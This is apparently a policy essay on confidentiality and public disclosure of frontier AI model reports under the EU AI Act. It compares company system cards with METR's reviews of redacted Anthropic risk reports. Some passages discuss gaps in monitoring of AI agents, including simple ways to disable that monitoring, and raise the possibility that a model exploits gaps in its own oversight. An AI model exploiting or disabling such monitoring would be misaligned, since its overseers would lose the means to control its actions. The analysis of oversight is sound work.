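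OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, commits the company to publishing the scope of its testing, the results for each category of risk and the reasoning behind a major release. The company may redact or summarise this information where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. The August 2025 system card for GPT-5 gave scores for several biology tests. It also explained that OpenAI was treating the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. This explanation is part of an argument about acceptable risk, which the Code does not clearly require companies to publish.

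In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to release key information about evaluations and deployment, without sensitive details. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with ordinary internet access scored 25 percent on average, and those who could also use the model scored 63 percent. Anthropic published the scores but not the plans. A leading developer's voluntary release of a worrying result undermines any general claim that dangerous-capability scores are too sensitive to publish.

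In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy and added regular risk reports, which cover its models together and explain why the company considers their overall risk acceptable. It publishes these reports with redactions, but in some circumstances outside reviewers can read a version with few redactions or none and publish their opinion of the company's reasoning.

Google publishes relatively short model cards. In November 2025, it added a separate report for Gemini 3 Pro under its Frontier Safety Framework. The report covered the main areas of risk and assessed whether the model had reached the capability levels that call for stronger safeguards. Readers can easily find the company's conclusion, but they still need the details of the tests to check it.

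Comparing the three companies is difficult because each uses its own risk categories, thresholds and tests. A score from Anthropic's weapons-planning trial cannot be compared with one from OpenAI's biology questions. The AI Office has the methods and sample answers, so it could make at least a rough comparison. To do the same, the public would need either a common test or summaries that describe the methods in enough detail, and Measure 10.2 requires neither.

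Two cases from spring 2025, before the Code applied, illustrate its gaps. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published the first model card on 16 April. Measure 10.2 sets no deadline, so a signatory could leave a similar interval today. Also in April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model. Under the Code, if OpenAI relied on the exemption for similarly safe models, it would have to justify a comparable decision to the AI Office but would not have to publish the justification.

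## Does confidentiality help or hinder the oversight of models?

Companies and officials defend confidentiality because they expect regulators to learn more when nothing leaks. Critics say it prevents outsiders from telling whether the company or the regulator is doing its job. The best evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In 2026, Anthropic let METR read material that the company had kept from the public.

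### Why companies and officials want secrecy

The argument about candour has support in several places. Lenaerts described merger control as a bargain in which companies hand over secrets because the law protects those secrets. Model providers made a similar point in their position paper on the second draft of the Code. They thought outside assessors would get less cooperation if the assessors published their results.

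The argument for confidentiality is stronger for AI models than for mergers, because a developer decides much of what there is to report. It designs many of the tests, chooses how demanding they are, and decides whether to record its doubts. A company that expected every score to be published would have a reason to run fewer tests that might produce bad results.

The Commission can demand information and fine a company that refuses, but it still depends partly on goodwill, because a demand cannot produce a test result that doesn't exist and officials have to know what to ask for. Confidentiality may encourage candour, but it doesn't guarantee it, since the Commission still did not get a full account of the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Virkkunen acknowledged.

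The security argument is easier to accept, at least as a reason to withhold details. In its public *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring did not cover everything its AI agents did inside the company, and that there were simple ways to disable it. It described those ways only in the private version, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. A model that had read about the gaps in its own monitoring might be able to use them. But Anthropic could still tell the public that the gaps existed, so this argument justifies withholding much less than a whole report.

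Each additional reader also creates another place from which documents can be stolen. According to *Updates*, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. Sending full Model Reports to dozens of universities and campaign groups would create many more targets, some with weaker defences.

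The third argument is that disclosure could help rivals. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made it most openly in November 2026, when defending the company's redactions to a METR report on the pace of Anthropic's research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

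This reasoning gives a safety justification for keeping a commercial secret. It is plausible, since a technique that speeds up one developer's research would probably speed up another's. But the technique is also worth a great deal of money to Anthropic, and an outsider can't tell whether the company kept it secret mainly for safety or for commercial reasons.

The distinction would matter in a request for documents, because a public interest in disclosure can override the exception for commercial interests but not the one for public security. A court might accept the security ground for a specific training method. It should be more sceptical about a bare statement that research is going twice as fast, because a rival couldn't learn from it how to achieve the same speed-up.

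### What outsiders cannot check

Parliament learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog, which Benifei complained about. Parliament and the Ombudsman have some ways to question the Commission, but neither routinely receives Model Reports.

The harder problem is that outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator is doing its job. If the AI Office reads a worrying report and does nothing, the public sees the same thing as when a reassuring report required no action. Bank supervisors also work largely in private, but banks publish audited accounts that investors and journalists can compare with the supervisor's behaviour. A developer that signed the Code may have to publish only a summary, and one that did not sign does not have to publish any account of systemic risk.

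Critics also object that companies can label almost any information commercially sensitive. Gauci's essay applies this objection to regulators' access, but it is weakest there because signatories must submit Model Reports without commercial redactions.

In the essay, Gauci also argues that regulators should see more information in confidence, but accepts that publishing it raises valid concerns about reverse engineering and harm to competition. Citing the essay in support of publishing Model Reports therefore attributes to it an argument it does not make.

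Overclaiming is a more serious problem in the public summaries, because the Code leaves "sensitive commercial information" undefined. Companies can fairly say that they know best what a rival could use, but they may also want to hide what would embarrass them, and their habits give reason to doubt their claims. The providers behind the position paper marked every page "Confidential", although most of it was argument about public rules. Privacy International's criticism of the Commission's 2024 rules suggests that regulators can overclaim too.

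Downstream companies have a narrower complaint, which Hugging Face raised when the draft Code reserved some evaluation results for authorities. A large bank can require the developer by contract to disclose those results, but a ten-person software firm usually has to accept the standard terms and do its own testing, which may miss dangers the developer already knows about.

More disclosure would not help everyone affected by AI. Someone rejected by a recruitment tool would learn little from a report about biological weapons and hacking, and would do better to ask how the tool reached its decision. The case for disclosure is much stronger for systemic risks. A criminal could use a model to shut down a hospital whose patients never chose that model and have no contract with its developer. The patients are unlikely to read a Model Report themselves, but researchers and journalists could read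 it on their behalf.

### What METR found behind the redactions

METR is one of the few outside groups that have compared what a frontier developer wrote privately with what it published. It does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but companies give it access to models and free usage, so it still depends on their cooperation.

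In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. They worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

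Withholding the examples therefore gave the public too favourable a view of a safeguard, as well as less detail. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, which counts in its favour. The case also shows that a reviewer can report the effect of secret evidence without revealing it.

A second comparison concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to find and fix problems. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2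 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The public statement was defensible, since the central estimate was below two. But the public version left out the company's doubt, and it is hard to see how a competitor could have used that. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

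The same comparison also gives some support to the argument that confidentiality encourages candour. Anthropic wrote more frankly in the version it did not expect to publish. If the law had required it to publish every word, it might never have written the sentence about exceeding a factor of two.

The largest redactions were in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR internal training data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

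*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on the assessment, points out that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would have helped readers judge whether progress is likely to continue. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident in this conclusion. Without that analysis, readers cannot judge whether METR's uncertainty was justified. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

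Including unreleased models also raised the estimated speed-up. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR used the same kind of benchmark index but included newer models that Anthropic had not released, and calculated 1.9 times. An outsider with only the public models would have arrived at the lower figure.

Some redactions hide nothing important. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato listed what METR had removed from the published report: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. None of the removed material affected METR's conclusions.

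METR has usually examined whether a company's conclusion holds, rather than whether the company was right to withhold the evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) covered a report that relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but did not assess whether Anthropic should have published more. The arrangement for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) comes closer to what the public needs, because METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts and could comment on the redactions.

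### What this implies for the AI Office's files

METR's reviews are weak evidence of how often public summaries mislead, and they can't be used to calculate a rate. They mostly concern one company, which volunteered and may well be more open than its competitors. Anthropic looked worse in two of the comparisons than in its public account, while the GPT-5 redactions made no difference.

The reviews also concern different documents. Anthropic's August report covered the company's models together, whereas a Model Report covers a particular model going on the market. Outsiders do not know whether Anthropic gave the AI Office the withheld examples. The Code requires a signatory to describe its safety measures and their limitations, so it might have to report a weakness in monitoring that it relied on to control a systemic risk. Much of the evidence about research speed came from interviews and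 unreleased models, and a Model Report could omit most of it without breaking the Code. Unless the AI Office has asked for that evidence, it may therefore know less than METR about research speed, the subject on which METR's evidence was most worrying.

The Commission can compel a provider to give it access to a model within the scope of the Act. METR's review was voluntary, so Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. But METR published its verdict, and the Commission has not promised to publish any of its own. The public has so far learned more about Anthropic's models from METR's review than from the Commission.

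METR's access has grown since. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had begun to receive company hardware, desks and almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. The company can presumably end the arrangement, which is the main weakness of any voluntary scheme. METR also gives the AI Office technical assistance, so the Office has at least one adviser with experience of this kind of comparison.

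### Which proposals would need a new law?

Gauci's proposals for changing Article 78 are the most detailed, and they concern what regulators can see. The other ideas in the table concern what the public can see, and some already exist in related laws or in METR's agreements with Anthropic.

| Proposal | Would it need a change to the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Give a reason for each redaction in a public summary | Not for signatories, if the Code changed; yes for everyone else |
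| State whether the redactions affect the conclusions | Not for signatories, if the Code changed; yes for everyone else |
| Publish summaries of the AI Office's evaluations | Not to permit it; yes to require it |
| Release fuller reports after a delay | Not if companies agree; yes to require it |
| Make companies prove harm before they withhold information from a regulator | Yes |
| Set a 30-day limit for justifying confidentiality claims | Yes, as a general rule |
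| Build secure facilities for examining models | No, but an industry levy to pay for them would need legislation |

Giving reasons for redactions would take developers fairly little work. Under Article 42 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes information from its public risk report must send the Commission the complete version with its reasons. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, goes further by requiring developers to say in the published document what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, so they would struggle to argue that a similar rule in the Code was impractical.

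Companies could write "commercially sensitive" beside every gap in their summaries. METR's agreement with Anthropic suggests a better rule. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers would learn far more from a sentence such as "the withheld examples make our monitoring look weaker" than from a label, and the sentence would reveal no method. Companies might not write that about themselves, but the AI Office has the full report and could check the summary against it, then ask for a correction before publishing any criticism of its own.

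Article 56 of the Act lets the AI Office encourage a review of the Code, so new redaction rules would not have to wait for Parliament and the Council. But providers objected to the stricter publication rules in earlier drafts, and a signatory that disliked the new version could leave. An amendment to the Act would take much longer, but it would bind Meta, which did not sign the Code, and any signatory that might otherwise leave.

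Published summaries of evaluations look like the most useful reform, because they would let people judge both the provider and the AI Office. The Commission could start now, provided it removed the information Article 78 protects and let the provider comment first. A legal duty to publish would stop the Commission from releasing only the evaluations that went smoothly. Legislators have already written a duty to publish decisions about AI systems, and could extend it to models and to completed evaluations.

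Delayed release suits trade secrets, which lose value as models age. The five-year period used as a rule of thumb in *Evonik Degussa* is too long for a product that its developer may replace within months. The Code could instead call for companies to release a fuller report once a successor has replaced the model, leaving out any attack methods that still work on newer models. This would come too late for anyone deciding whether to use the old model. It could still make companies more careful, because an executive who approved a misleading summary would know that outsiders would eventually read the original. The company would have to store the original until then, because the AI Office's duty to delete data it no longer needs would make it hard for the Office to keep a copy.

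Gauci's essay calls for independent technical assessors and structured procedures for confidential access, and the July 2026 rules now provide both for general-purpose models. The essay also proposes that if a company fails to justify a confidentiality claim within 30 days, the regulator should automatically get the information in a secure environment. For models, the Commission can already set a deadline for an answer and fine a company that misses it. The proposal would therefore help national authorities more than the Commission, and so would secure facilities like those the essay recommends for examining algorithms.

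Gauci's proposal to shift the burden of proof is more debatable. Companies would have to show a specific harm before withholding anything from a regulator, which would mean rewriting the "strictly necessary" limit in Article 78(2). This would avoid arguments about access, but the AI Office would also collect more secrets than it needed and have to protect them all.

Gauci's third legal reform would amend Article 78 to prohibit categorical refusals. This would do little for the AI Office, because the article gives companies no right to refuse its requests categorically. A similar rule could matter much more for the public. If legislators specified that the Commission may not presume a whole Model Report confidential, officials would have to read the report and justify each passage they withheld, even after opening a case.
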